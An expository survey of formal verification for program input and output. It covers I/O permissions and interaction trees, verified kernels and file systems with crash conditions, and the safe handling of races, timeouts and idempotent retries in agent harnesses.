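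The programs total 94 lines of code and have 299 lines of annotation. VeriFast does little proof search, so a programmer must tell it when to unfold a definition such as `reads`. This is why the annotations are long and the running times are short. The programs are tiny, and the paper leaves a realistic case study to future work.

### Buffered output

The 2015 method has trouble with one of the most common output functions, putchar, which C programs call to print a character. On Unix-like systems, putchar usually stores the character in a *buffer*, an area of memory, and sends the whole buffer with the system call write when the buffer is full, because each request to the operating system takes time. Calling flush sends the contents immediately.

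In a simple specification, putchar moves the token from one place to the next. This is wrong for buffered output, because putchar may only have changed some memory, and the token should move when write runs. In the original logic, an assertion token(T) gives the token's position and cannot include the contents of a buffer.

In 2019, Penninckx and colleagues solved this problem by letting any assertion serve as a place. Having a token at the place P now simply means that P holds, and P may describe memory as well as permissions. The permission putchar_(P, c, Q) connects the action of printing c with a precondition P and a postcondition Q. They call it an *abstract nested Hoare triple*: "nested" because it stands inside the precondition of another triple, and "abstract" because the program that uses putchar doesn't know what P and Q are. A program that prints "hi" has the specification

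{P1 * putchar_(P1, 'h', P2) * putchar_(P2, 'i', P3)} main() {P3}

The program starts with P1. It can obtain P2 only by printing h, and P3 only by then printing i.

For the buffered version, let p0, p1 and p2 be places in the original sense, with permissions to write h from p0 to p1 and i from p1 to p2. Let Buffered(p) mean that the buffer contains some text and that the token is at a place from which writing this text leads to p. The places P1, P2 and P3 in the program's specification are then Buffered(p0), Buffered(p1) and Buffered(p2).

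| Moment | Buffer | Output so far | Token | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | none | p0 | Buffered(p0) |
| After putchar('h') | h | none | p0 | Buffered(p1) |
| After putchar('i') | hi | none | p0 | Buffered(p2) |
| After flush() | empty | hi | p2 | Buffered(p2) |

In the program's proof, each putchar advances the token, but the actual token stays at p0 until flush calls write. The proof remains valid whether putchar is a system call, uses a buffer, or only stores characters in memory.

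A specification in terms of write is stricter. If it requires the token to be at p2 when the program ends, the program must call flush after the two calls to putchar, because the text may still be in the buffer. Specifications at both levels can be correct, but only the stricter one guarantees that the text has left the program.

Suppose a program mixes the two levels by calling beep, a system call, and then putchar. The permission for beep does not cover the buffer, so after the beep it is unclear whether the program still owns the buffer that putchar needs. Penninckx and colleagues therefore require every such permission to satisfy a version of the frame rule. For beep, this means that if the call leads from P to Q, it also leads from P * R to Q * R. If R is the empty buffer, the program still has it after the beep.

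*Abstract I/O Specification* (Penninckx, Timany and Jacobs, 2019), a longer account of the method, applies it to a chat server with two members. For each member, one thread (a part of the program that runs alongside the others) receives messages and puts them in a shared queue. Another thread takes messages from the queue and sends them to both members. The specification requires both members to receive the same sequence of messages, with each member's messages in their original order. The queue is in memory, but the threads' specifications treat it like a network connection. If a developer later moves the threads to separate computers, their proofs still apply.

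Treating memory as input poses a problem because the permission to receive a message specifies the message beforehand, but the message depends on which thread runs first. The paper addresses this with *prophecy variables*, ghost variables whose value is fixed in advance and must agree with what the program later does. Penninckx and colleagues checked the theory and the examples with Coq, the proof software on which Ynot is built.

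### From one program to a whole system

An I/O specification restricts a single program, but some requirements concern many programs at once. For example, when a group of computers elects a leader, there must never be two leaders, and a single computer cannot observe whether there are. Igloo, a method by Sprenger and colleagues, starts with a model of the whole system and derives an I/O specification for each program from it.

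The main example is an election among computers in a ring. Each computer has a different number and sends it to its neighbour. A computer passes on any number greater than its own and discards smaller ones. If it receives its own number, it declares itself the leader. In a ring where computer 3 sends to computer 7, 7 sends to 5 and 5 sends to 3, computer 7 discards the 3. Computer 3 passes on the 5, but computer 7 discards that too. Computers 5 and 3 both pass on the 7, so it returns to computer 7, which declares itself the leader.

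Igloo gets from this idea to verified code in six steps:

1. The abstract model describes only the requirement. It has a single event, the election of a leader, which cannot happen if another computer is already the leader.
2. The protocol model adds the ring and a network that can lose, duplicate and reorder messages. Sprenger and colleagues prove that a computer can receive its own number only if that number is the largest, so every election in this model is also possible in the abstract one.
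3. The interface model adjusts the events to the functions of a real network library. The protocol receives and forwards a number in one event, whereas a program needs one function call to receive it and another to send it. The model therefore gains an input buffer and an output buffer for each computer.
4. The model is then divided into one model for each computer and one for the network.
5. Each computer's model becomes an I/O specification.
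6. A verification tool proves that the program satisfies this specification.

The link between model and permissions is in the fifth step. The specification has the form

∃t. token(t) * P(t, s₀)

where s₀ is the initial state of the computer's model. For every event that is possible in a state s, P(t, s) contains a permission that leads from t to a new place t′, together with P(t′, s′), where s′ is the state after the event. For example, if the number 7 is in the output buffer, there is a permission to send 7 to the neighbour. If it isn't, there is no such permission. Sprenger and colleagues proved, once for all models of this kind, that the specification permits exactly the traces that the model permits.

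The program doesn't have to follow the model exactly. In the model, the output buffer collects every number that the computer may send. The verified program stores only the largest number it has seen, because smaller ones can never win. The proof shows that this number is always in the model's output buffer, so the program has permission to send it.

The postcondition in the last step is "true", so the whole guarantee comes from the permissions in the precondition. Igloo therefore proves that there are never two leaders, but not that the computers ever elect one.

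### What Igloo verified

Sprenger and colleagues wrote three versions of the election program, two in Java and one in Python. They verified the Java programs with VeriFast and the Python program with Nagini. All three can take part in the same election. Describing the permissions to VeriFast took fewer than 25 lines and required no changes to VeriFast.

Their second system keeps copies of a log on several servers. One server, the primary, receives new entries and copies them to the backups before it answers the client. When it answers, every backup's log must begin with the full contents of the primary's log. If the primary fails, a backup takes over. The proof needs nine invariants (statements that remain true throughout every run) and assumes that the programs can reliably detect which servers have failed. In the implementation, the script that shut the servers down also reported the failures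 to a stand-in for the failure detector.

The third system is a standard protocol by which one computer checks the identity of another. The initiator sends a *nonce*, a value that it uses only once. The responder signs a message that contains this nonce, a nonce of its own and the initiator's name. Sprenger and colleagues proved that the initiator and the responder agree on their names and both nonces, even if an attacker controls the entire network. The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures and that the code that converts messages to bytes and back is correct.

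These results depend on further assumptions. The real network and operating system must not do anything that the model of the environment excludes. Each program must also start with the right settings, such as its neighbour's address, which usually come from a script that nobody has verified. Sprenger and colleagues also translated the specifications by hand from Isabelle/HOL, the proof software in which they built the models, into the language of each verification tool. If they made a mistake in the translation, a program could be proved to meet the wrong specification.

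In 2020, Igloo's developers were also applying it to SCION, an Internet architecture designed for security. They were proving security properties of the protocol and verifying the input and output, memory safety, and flow of secret information in the router software already in use.

### Security protocols in existing code

Igloo requires users to develop the models and prove the steps between them for each new system. In *Sound Verification of Security Protocols* (2022), Arquint, Wolf and colleagues automated much of this work for security protocols. Their tool translates a protocol model written for Tamarin into one I/O specification for each role in the protocol. Tamarin is an automatic prover that has been used to analyse mobile phone and payment card protocols, among others. They proved the translation correct for all Tamarin models that meet a few formatting conditions, so users do not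 have to repeat that part of the proof.

Their running example is a key exchange between Alice and Bob. Alice sends a value computed from her secret, Bob replies with a signed message containing her value and one of his own, and Alice answers with a signed message. Both can then compute the same secret key. The I/O specification permits Alice's last step only if she has received a message with the right contents and Bob's valid signature. Her program receives only bytes, so using the permission requires a proof that these bytes represent such a message. If a programmer leaves out the signature check, this can't be proved and verification fails. A permission can therefore require a program to check its input before it acts.

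In the basic proof rule, an action always uses up its permission. Arquint and colleagues also use a more realistic contract for sending, in which the send function reports whether it succeeded. If it succeeded, the token advances. If it failed, the token stays where it was and the program keeps the permission, so it may try again.

They tested the method on WireGuard, a widely used program for virtual private networks, which encrypt the data they carry. They verified a substantial part of the official Go implementation of its key exchange, and the verified code can communicate with the full version. Because the translation preserves trace properties, the code also has the secrecy and authentication properties proved for the model. Both the model and the guarantee for the code assume an attacker who can intercept, change and block every message but cannot break the cryptography.

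## How does a proof about a program reach the operating system?

A proof about a program that prints text relies on an assumed rule for putchar, such as the rule that moves the token from one place to the next. When the program runs, putchar is a request to the operating system's kernel, which stores the character in its own buffer until a driver passes it to the device. If a bug in the kernel lost every tenth character, the proof would still be valid, but the text on the console would have gaps. Similarly, a rule for send correctly describes the bytes on the network only if the kernel's send obeys the rule.

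If the kernel has a formal specification, someone can try to prove that it obeys the rule. But program proofs and kernel proofs usually come from different teams with different tools. I/O permissions and tokens are assertions in separation logic, whereas a kernel's specification may be an ordinary function from one kernel state to the next. *From C to Interaction Trees* (Koh, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses interaction trees as a single description of external behaviour intended for both kinds of proof.

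### Interaction trees

An interaction tree describes which external actions a program performs and in what order, without describing its memory. There are three ways to build one:

- Ret(r) ends the program with the result r.
- Tau(t) takes one silent internal step and continues as the tree t.
- Vis(e, k) performs the visible action e and continues as the tree k(x), where x is the reply. The function k, called the *continuation*, gives the rest of the tree for every possible reply.

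A program that forever reads a number and prints it again is the tree

echo = Vis(read, x ⇒ Vis(write(x), _ ⇒ echo))

where x ⇒ … is the function that takes a reply x to the tree after the arrow. The tree starts with a read and has one branch for every number that could arrive. On the branch for 7, the next action is write(7), and on the branch for 8 it is write(8). The reply to the write doesn't matter, and after it the whole tree begins again. The definition allows infinite trees, as the greatest fixpoint did for the endless printing program. In a shorter notation, the same tree is

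echo = (x ← read; write(x); echo)

Unlike the I/O permission read(T1, X, T2), a tree contains no prediction, because the reply selects the branch only when it arrives.

Following one path from the root gives a trace, for example ⟨read → 7, write(7), read → 8⟩. A tree t *refines* a tree u, written t ⊑ u, if every trace of t is also a trace of u. For example, the tree that echoes a single number and then ends refines echo. Silent steps leave no entry in the trace, and Koh and colleagues treat two trees as equivalent if they differ only in finite runs of such steps. The tree spin = Tau(spin), which describes a program that computes forever without communicating, has an endless run of silent steps, so it is not equivalent to a program that ends.

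### The remaining tree as a resource

The Verified Software Toolchain (VST) is a tool for proving C programs correct with separation logic inside Coq. It uses the formal definition of C that belongs to CompCert, a verified compiler. Koh and colleagues added an assertion ITree(t) to VST, which means that the program may still do whatever the tree t allows. Like an I/O permission, it is an owned resource that corresponds to no memory cell. With this assertion, the rules for reading and printing a character are

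{ITree(r ← read; k(r))} x := getchar() {ITree(k(x))}

{ITree(write(v); k)} putchar(v) {ITree(k)}

Each call removes the first action from the tree. A proof of the echo program starts with ITree(echo). After x := getchar(), it has ITree(write(x); echo), and after putchar(x) it has ITree(echo) again for the next round of the loop. If the programmer typed putchar(x + 1) instead, the proof would fail at that call because the only available action is write(x).

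A program may do less than its tree allows, so if t ⊑ u, the proof may replace ITree(u) with ITree(t). The opposite replacement would add permissions. If a call such as recv (which receives bytes from a network connection) fails, the tree stays unchanged, as the token does after a failed send.

Nothing in the running program corresponds to the tree, so something has to stop a proof from replacing it with a more permissive one. VST normally lets a proof update ghost state between any two steps of the program, if the update is compatible with all other ghost state. Mansky, Honoré and Appel (2020), in *Connecting Higher-Order Separation Logic to a First-Order Outside World*, solved this problem with two copies of the tree, one owned by the environment and the other by the program. The copies must agree, and changing the tree requires both. Both are available only during an external call, so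 arithmetic and assignments cannot affect the tree.

### The swap server

Koh and colleagues used these trees to verify a small network server written in C. The server stores one fixed-size message, initially all zeros. When a client sends a new message, it receives the stored one in exchange. If client A sends "abc", it gets "000" back. If client B then sends "def", it gets "abc".

The specification is a tree that describes a server handling one client at a time. In each round, the server either accepts a new connection or picks an open one, receives a whole message on it and returns the stored message.

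The C program instead switches between clients, so that one slow client doesn't keep all the others waiting. Its main loop queries the operating system for connections that are ready, then reads or writes some bytes on each. Every connection has a buffer for incoming bytes and another for outgoing bytes, so the server can hold half of one client's message while it finishes its exchange with another.

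The network can also change the order in which clients receive answers. The clients connect through TCP, a standard protocol that keeps the bytes of each connection in order but does not coordinate different connections. Suppose the server answers A first and B second, but the answer to A takes longer to arrive. B then receives "abc" before A receives "000". Read literally, the specification forbids this order, so even a correct server would violate it.

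Koh and colleagues therefore compare only what the clients can observe. In their model of the network, each connection has a buffer in each direction for bytes in transit. A trace at the server and a trace at the clients match if a single run of this model can produce both. The server is correct if every client-side trace it can produce matches some server-side trace that the specification allows. They call this relation *network refinement*.

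In the example, what the clients saw is explained by the server-side trace in which A gets a complete answer before B does. If both had received "000", no trace allowed by the specification would explain it, because the later request should have returned the other client's message. The theorem also excludes replies to half a message or to a client that has sent nothing. But it allows the server to stop at any point, because the clients could not distinguish a stopped server from a network that lost everything from some moment on.

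### Proofs, tests and assumptions

The proof about the swap server has two parts, connected by a second interaction tree called the implementation model. This tree includes the C program's list of connections and its buffers, but no pointers. In the first part, Koh and colleagues used VST to prove that the C program performs only the network operations that the implementation model allows. In the second, they proved that the implementation model network-refines the one-client-at-a-time specification. CompCert's correctness proof extends the result from the C source to assembly code.

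They also tested the compiled server with QuickChick, a tool that checks a program against a specification on random inputs. A test client opened several connections and sent random messages on them. A checker then searched for a reordering of the observed trace that the specification allows.

These tests found no bugs. To see whether they could have found any, the team planted 12 bugs of kinds common in C programs, such as pointer errors, and tested each one 29 times. The tester always caught five of the bugs on the first test and another six by the second. The last bug changed the return value of recv and went undetected for up to nine tests. It sometimes stopped the server from responding, which the specification permits, so the tester discarded up to three thousand cases without a response.

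Koh and colleagues assumed the rules for the system calls. If the rule for recv had left out the possibility of failure, for example, they could have verified a server that mishandles every failed call. They ran the server on CertiKOS, a kernel with its own correctness proof, but they had connected that proof to theirs only partly, and only for recv. CertiKOS had no verified implementation of TCP, so they also had to assume how the network code behaved.

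### Proving the rules for system calls

Mansky and colleagues completed this connection for two simpler calls, getchar and putchar. Their example program reads digits from the console and prints the running total after each one, so if the user types 1, 2 and 3, it prints 1, 3 and 6. It stops once the total reaches 1,000 or the user types something other than a digit.

The first step leads from separation logic to ordinary memory. VST's assertions describe a memory with added information about ownership and ghost state, none of which exists in the kernel. Mansky and colleagues therefore wrote a second specification for each call that mentions only the plain bytes in memory, the arguments, the return value and the interaction tree. They call the first version "juicy" and the second "dry". Two implications connect them:

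- Before the call, the juicy precondition must imply the dry one. The program's proof establishes the former, and the kernel needs the latter.
- After the call, the dry postcondition must imply the juicy one, which the program's proof then uses.

The second implication is harder because it has to restore the ownership and ghost state that the dry version left out. This is possible because a typical input or output call changes at most a plain buffer, and everything else in memory keeps its ownership and ghost state. According to Mansky and colleagues, about 140 of the roughly 210 Linux system calls that are not specific to Linux or to one platform fit this pattern.

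The second step connects the dry specification to the kernel. CertiKOS specifies a call as a function that takes the current kernel state, returns a new one and adds any events to a log. The function gets any input it needs from an *oracle*, which stands in for the environment and supplies the next event. The proof must hold for every permissible oracle, so it doesn't depend on what the user types.

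The kernel's log contains past events, whereas the program's tree contains future ones. Mansky and colleagues relate them using the tree before a call, the tree after it, and the events the call added to the log. Putting the new events in front of any trace of the later tree must produce a trace of the earlier tree. Suppose the tree is `write(7); echo` before the call and `echo` after it. The condition holds if the kernel logged `write(7)` but fails if it logged `write(8)`, because no trace of `write(7); echo` begins with `write(8)`.

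They proved both steps for getchar and putchar. Their main theorem covers every C program verified with VST that uses only calls connected in this way. By this theorem, at each moment of a run, the communication the kernel has logged for the program is the beginning of a trace that the program's original tree allows. For these two calls, the rules are now theorems about the kernel's specification, and CertiKOS has a proof that its code meets this specification.

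### What the program reads and what the user types

CertiKOS stores incoming characters in a buffer of limited size and discards new ones when the buffer is full. If a user types 1, 2 and 3 and the kernel discards the 2, the running-total program prints 1 and 4. This run satisfies the specification because the read events in the tree are the characters getchar returned, not the keys the user pressed.

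Mansky and colleagues also proved that every character getchar returns arrived at the device earlier, and that no two returned characters correspond to the same arrival. The program may still miss a character. For output, the kernel's specification of putchar turns a line feed into a line feed and a carriage return, while the program's tree contains a single write. The exact relation between the two levels therefore has to be worked out for each call.

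During a system call, the processor switches from user mode to kernel mode, in which the kernel can use the devices, and later switches back. The theorem also assumes that the program cannot distinguish this from an ordinary function call. To prove this assumption, Mansky and colleagues would have to carry their result down to assembly code and account for events such as the kernel pausing one program to run another. They estimated that they had covered more than half of the distance between VST and CertiKOS.

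### The verified light bulb

A simple device may not need a kernel. *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) verifies a controller that receives commands over Ethernet and switches a light bulb on or off. It represents the application program, the device drivers, the compiler and the processor as one mathematical object in Coq, with a single correctness proof. The theorem covers both the software and the processor, from the arrival of a network packet to the signal for the lamp's switch.

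The team first built the controller from conventional parts, using a commercial microcontroller and C code compiled by GCC, a widely used but unverified compiler. They then replaced the hardware and the software separately with versions defined in Coq, and showed that each new part worked with the conventional version of the other. The verified processor ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured.

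Adam Chlipala, one of the developers, argues in *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* that verifying more layers can reduce what people have to trust. For example, a program might read the 101st element of a list of 100. The proof about the program might assume that this returns a harmless default value. The proof about the compiler might follow the rules of C, which let the compiler do anything with such a program, including removing its safety checks. Each proof would be correct by its own definition of the language, but the compiled program could still misbehave. Combining the proofs into a single theorem requires them to use the same definition, so one of them would fail.

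A person who checks the final theorem therefore doesn't have to read the definition of the programming language or of the processor's instructions. Those definitions may still contain errors, but none that make the theorem false. The person only has to trust the specifications at the top and bottom, which describe how the lamp should respond to packets and how the hardware behaves. The rule for putchar also moved from the trusted part to the middle. A false rule for a system call could have invalidated the swap server result, but after Mansky and colleagues connected putchar to the kernel, a false rule for it would have made their proof fail.

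For the light bulb, the trusted part still includes everything outside the digital system, such as the wiring and the lamp. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) later verified only the software side of a more demanding device, a garage-door opener that responds only to the holder of a private key. The opener's specification relates network packets to machine code and to the mathematics of the encryption method.

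### A kernel and its shell

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified the kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like system, together with the switch between user mode and kernel mode, which Mansky and colleagues had assumed without proof. They also verified a shell and several programs, such as echo and cat.

The theorem describes traces of the bytes that enter and leave through the console and the moments when the machine gains or loses power. If the user types "echo hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of the specified error messages, followed by the shell's next prompt.

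The proof is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It builds on an existing formal model of RISC-V processors, to which Kaashoek and Zeldovich added memory, a disk and other devices. They used AI agents extensively to write the proofs, which they did not have to read because Rocq, the current version of Coq, checks them. The project took 102 days. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million.

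They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the processor model. The bug in the model is a useful warning, because everyone who uses the theorem has to trust the model.

The theorem covers only safety properties and doesn't establish noninterference between processes. If the user runs an unverified program in the system's sandbox, such as a script that an AI agent has just written, that program may print anything until the next restart, although the kernel's proof guarantees that it cannot corrupt the kernel. Restricting what the script prints would require a proof about the script or a further restriction on its access to the console.

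### Where trust begins

| Work | What the theorem describes | Where trust begins |
|---|---|---|
| Swap server (Koh and colleagues) | Messages that clients can observe | The rules for system calls, and the model of the network |
| Console programs on CertiKOS (Mansky and colleagues) | Characters read and written through system calls | The switch into the kernel and back, and the models of the devices |
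| Light bulb (Erbsen and colleagues) | Network packets and the lamp's switch | The model of the hardware below the processor design |
| xv6 and its shell (Kaashoek and Zeldovich) | Bytes on the console | The models of the processor, memory and devices |

All four results also depend on the proof-checking software and on a top-level specification that describes what people actually want.

The first row is closest to how a verified agent harness would run today. Koh and colleagues also ran their server on Linux and macOS, where the rules for the network calls are only assumptions about the kernel. A proof about a harness on an ordinary Linux machine would rely on the same kind of assumptions. It could show that the harness never requests a forbidden send, as long as its earlier system calls behaved as the rules describe. Whether a permitted send puts the right bytes on the network would depend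 on Linux.

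## How are files and networks specified when they can fail?

A first attempt at specifying a tool called write_file might be

{true} write_file(p, s) {p ↦ s}

where p ↦ s now means that the path p leads to a file with the contents s. Real machines don't keep to this triple. Another process may rename a folder in the path just before the call, or overwrite the file just after it. If the file is on a remote server, the server may write s correctly and the network may then lose the reply, so the caller sees an error although the file is there. The power may also fail when only half of s has reached the disk.

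A power failure doesn't make the Hoare triple false, because partial correctness covers only runs that finish. But the disk keeps its contents, and whatever program starts after the reboot has to work with them.

### What a disk may contain after a crash

*Using Crash Hoare Logic for Certifying the FSCQ File System* (Chen, Ziegler and colleagues, 2015) presents the first file system with a machine-checked proof that covers crashes. Crash Hoare logic adds a third assertion, the *crash condition*, to the precondition and postcondition. The stored data must satisfy the crash condition if execution stops at any moment.

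To specify how files behave after a crash, we need to know what the disk can contain at that point. Disks save time by collecting writes in a buffer and carrying them out later, possibly in a different order. Chen and colleagues therefore describe each block, a fixed-size piece of the disk, by a pair ⟨v, E⟩, where v is the value a program last wrote and E is the set of earlier values that may still be on the disk instead.

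- Reading the block returns v.
- Writing w changes ⟨v, E⟩ to ⟨w, E ∪ {v}⟩.
- The operation sync waits until v is on the disk, which leaves ⟨v, ∅⟩.
- After a crash, the block contains v or any one of the values in E, whatever happened to the other blocks.

The specification of a write to block a is then

precondition: a ↦ ⟨v, E⟩ * R
postcondition: a ↦ ⟨w, E ∪ {v}⟩ * R
crash condition: (a ↦ ⟨v, E⟩ * R) ∨ (a ↦ ⟨w, E ∪ {v}⟩ * R)

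where R describes the rest of the disk. The crash condition describes the disk just before the crash, when the outcome of unfinished writes is still open. This way R can stay the same in all three lines. A description of the disk after the crash would have to settle the unfinished writes in R as well.

Accounting for a crash at any moment adds only one proof obligation per step, which is to show that the step's crash condition implies the crash condition of the whole program.

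Suppose block 1 holds one account's balance, 100, and block 2 holds another's, 50. To move 30 from the first account to the second, a program writes 70 to block 1 and 80 to block 2. If the machine crashes before a sync, the disk may contain 100 and 50, 70 and 50, 100 and 80, or 70 and 80. In the second case the total is 30 too low, and in the third it is 30 too high.

### The log and the recovery procedure

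FSCQ prevents such mixtures with a *write-ahead log*, a reserved area of the disk in which it first records what it is going to do. The transfer takes four steps:

1. Write 70 and 80 to the log, and sync.
2. Write a commit record that lists the blocks in which these values belong, and sync.
3. Copy the values to blocks 1 and 2, and sync.
4. Clear the commit record, and sync.

After a reboot, a recovery procedure looks for the commit record. If it finds one, it repeats steps 3 and 4. If it doesn't, it ignores the log, and the balances are either both old or, if step 4 had finished, both new. A crash during step 3 can leave any of the four combinations in blocks 1 and 2, but the log then contains both new values, so recovery copies them again.

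Every sync is necessary. Without the first, the commit record could reach the disk before the 80, and recovery would copy whatever the log happened to contain. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier studies found crash-recovery bugs even in mature Linux file systems.

The machine may also crash during recovery. Chen and colleagues proved that the recovery procedure's crash condition implies its own precondition, so it can simply start again, any number of times. From this and the specification of the transfer, their logic derives a combined guarantee for the transfer together with its recovery:

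- If the transfer returns normally, the balances are 70 and 80.
- If the machine crashes and recovery finishes, the balances are either 100 and 50 or 70 and 80.

A program that gets a normal return knows that the money has moved, but after a reboot it has to check whether it has. If the machine crashes during every recovery, the combined specification guarantees nothing.

FSCQ runs every system call that changes the disk as one such transaction. For example, its specification of rename describes the folders and files as a tree, and the call as moving a subtree from the old path to the new one. After a crash and recovery, the tree is either the one from before the move or the one with the move completed.

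FSCQ's code and proofs total 31,397 lines. Several researchers worked on them for about a year and a half, mostly on the specifications and proofs. Checking the proofs in Coq takes 11 hours. In one comparison, building a small operating system took 3.7 seconds on FSCQ and 2.2 seconds on ext4, a standard Linux file system, configured with comparable logging. The theorem assumes that a faulty machine stops instead of continuing with wrong data, and that the disk writes each block either completely or not at all. Users also have to trust the Haskell compiler and a small unverified driver that connects FSCQ to Linux.

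### Replacing a file

Programs often replace a file by writing the new text to a temporary file, flushing it (forcing it onto the disk) and renaming it over the old file. The disk model shows why each step is there. Suppose an empty file tmp.txt already exists on the disk, each text fits in one block, and the folder's list of names occupies another. Renaming tmp.txt to report.txt then changes only the folder block.

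| Last completed step | Possible disk contents after a crash |
|---|---|
| None | report.txt has the old text, and tmp.txt is empty |
| Write the new text to tmp.txt | report.txt has the old text, and tmp.txt is empty or has the new text |
| Flush tmp.txt | report.txt has the old text, and tmp.txt has the new text |
| Rename tmp.txt to report.txt | Either as in the row above, or report.txt has the new text and tmp.txt is gone |
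| Flush the folder | report.txt has the new text, and tmp.txt is gone |

A crash in the middle of a step leaves something from the row before it or the row after it. In every row, report.txt contains one complete text, so the whole program satisfies the crash condition

report.txt ↦ old ∨ report.txt ↦ new

Without the first flush, both the text block and the folder block have unfinished writes after the rename, and the folder block may reach the disk first. A crash at that point can leave report.txt pointing to an empty block, with both the old and the new text gone. The postcondition is the same with or without the flush, so only the crash condition reveals the mistake.

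FSCQ doesn't offer a flush because each call's changes are already on disk when it returns, so writing and renaming are enough to replace a file safely. Chen and colleagues note that POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, is vague about crashes and that file systems behave differently in practice. A proof about file replacement therefore depends on how accurately its crash model describes the underlying file system.

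Recovery also cannot undo an external effect. If an agent emails a customer that the new report is in place, and the machine crashes before the last flush, the old report may come back even though the email has already been sent. To prevent this, the send's precondition has to require that the folder block has no earlier values left that could return after a crash.

### Paths that other processes can change

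A program that owns a memory cell knows that nobody else will change it, but a program that knows a file's path has no such assurance. To follow /work/report.txt, the operating system looks up "work" in the root folder and then "report.txt" in the folder it finds. If another process renames the "work" folder, the path no longer leads to the file, even though the file itself is unchanged. Links can also make two paths lead to the same file, which is another case of aliasing.

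Separation logic can still describe a file operation without describing the whole disk. Let entry(d, n, x) mean that folder d contains the name n and that this name leads to x, and let file(x, s) mean that x is a file with the contents s. Then a write satisfies

{entry(root, "work", d) * entry(d, "report.txt", x) * file(x, old)}

write_file("/work/report.txt", new)

{entry(root, "work", d) * entry(d, "report.txt", x) * file(x, new)}

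The precondition contains the entries along the path and the file at its end. The frame rule adds all other files and folders unchanged. But a process that writes to /work/notes.txt at the same time also needs entry(root, "work", d), and the operator * doesn't let both processes own it. So the logic needs a way to share the entry for reading, provided neither process renames or deletes the folder while the other is using it.

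Without such a condition, a precondition that was true when a program checked it can be false when the call runs. Suppose a harness allows an agent to write only inside /work. The harness checks that /work/out.txt is an ordinary file and then calls write_file. Between the check and the call, another process replaces out.txt with a link to a file outside /work. The write changes that file, even though the check was correct when the harness made it.

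In a proof, this mistake occurs when we join two triples. If a check establishes R and a write needs R, we can put them in sequence only if R is still true when the write begins. This is automatic when R describes a variable that belongs to the program. For a shared file system, we have to prove that R is *stable*, meaning that no other process can make it false. The postcondition of write_file has the same weakness, because p ↦ s may be true when write_file returns and false a moment later.

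One remedy is to make the assertion stable, for example by giving the agent a folder that no other process can change. Another is to move the check into the call. Many systems have an operation that creates a file only if the name is free, with no gap between looking and creating. Its postcondition needs two cases:

(r = ok ∧ p ↦ s) ∨ (r = exists ∧ the file system is unchanged)

An operation that can report failure can have "true" as its precondition, so the caller doesn't depend on an earlier check that may no longer hold. Databases offer something similar for updates. A program that has read version 7 of a record asks the database to save its change only if the record is still at version 7. If someone else has changed the record in the meantime, the database reports a conflict and the program has to read the record again.

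### A payment that times out

Crashes and other processes are at least on the same machine as the file. When a harness sends a request over a network, it may never learn what happened at the other end. Suppose that it asks a payment service to charge a customer $30 and no reply arrives in time. The harness's own trace is ⟨charge(30) → timeout⟩. If we also record the moment at which the service makes the charge, at least three traces fit:

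- ⟨request, timeout⟩: the network lost the request.
- ⟨request, charge, timeout⟩: the service charged the customer, and the network lost the reply.
- ⟨request, timeout, charge⟩: the request was slow, and the charge comes later.

An honest postcondition has to allow for all of them. Let L be the service's list of charges before the call, and suppose that nobody else is charging this customer. After the call, one of the following holds:

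- r = ok and charges = L ++ [30]
- r = timeout and charges = L ++ [30]
- r = timeout, charges = L, and no request is in transit
- r = timeout, charges = L, and a request for 30 is in transit

Whether a request is in transit is ghost state, since the harness cannot read it. If the network can deliver a request twice, even r = ok needs another case, where charges = L ++ [30, 30].

For security protocols, Arquint and colleagues used a send contract that lets the program keep its I/O permission if the send fails. This works when the error means that nothing left the machine. After a timeout, however, the program would keep its permission to make a payment that may already have gone through.

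The harness could ask the service for its list of charges before trying again. If the list contains the 30, the payment is done. If it doesn't, the first request may be lost or only delayed, and a retry is right only if it is lost. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that no retry rule based only on what the client observes can be right in both cases. Take any rule that ensures the customer is charged within ten minutes when the network loses the first request. Under this rule, the client must send a second request within those ten minutes, because nothing else can produce the charge. If the first request instead takes an hour to arrive, the client observes the same things for the first ten minutes and sends the same second request. After an hour, the customer has paid twice.

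The proof no longer applies if the service guarantees a maximum delay. The client can then wait that long, plus the time the list of charges takes to update, before checking it. Li remarks that few services document such a limit. A client can also avoid double charges by never retrying, but then some payments never happen.

### Idempotency keys

An operation is *idempotent* if performing it twice leaves the same state as performing it once, which makes it harmless to repeat. Moving a calendar event to Friday is idempotent, for example, but sending an email is not. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) gives every tool a flag for this property. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has a similar flag, but it is only advisory.

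An *idempotency key* makes a payment safe to repeat as well. The client invents a key k for one intended payment and sends it with every attempt. The service carries out each key at most once, and if the key arrives again, it returns the original result. Let paid(k) be the number of charges the service has made under k. The specification becomes

{paid(k) ≤ 1} r := charge(30, k) {paid(k) ≤ 1 ∧ (r = ok → paid(k) = 1)}

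After a timeout, the client still can't tell whether paid(k) is 0 or 1, but it can safely repeat the call with the same key until r = ok, at which point paid(k) = 1. If the first request arrives late, it doesn't cause a second payment, because it also carries k. The condition paid(k) ≤ 1 holds throughout, even if no reply ever arrives and the client retries forever.

The client must not lose the key. If a harness sends the request, crashes, and generates a new key after the reboot, the service will treat the second attempt as a separate payment. The harness should write the key to disk and flush it before the first attempt, and the service has to keep its record of used keys just as safely.

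Proofs about distributed systems don't always cover this storage. Chen and colleagues give the example of Verdi, a framework for verifying distributed systems in Coq. Verdi's proofs assume a description of the data that a machine keeps when it reboots. The running system relies on other software, such as an ordinary file system, to keep that data, and nobody has proved that this software does so correctly.

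### How agents handle uncertain outcomes

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested an agent on simulated tools with four kinds of fault. A call could time out after the tool had started to act, have an effect that stayed invisible for a while, do only part of its work, or conflict with someone else's change. At the highest of three fault levels, the probabilities of these faults were 35%, 25%, 15% and 10% respectively.

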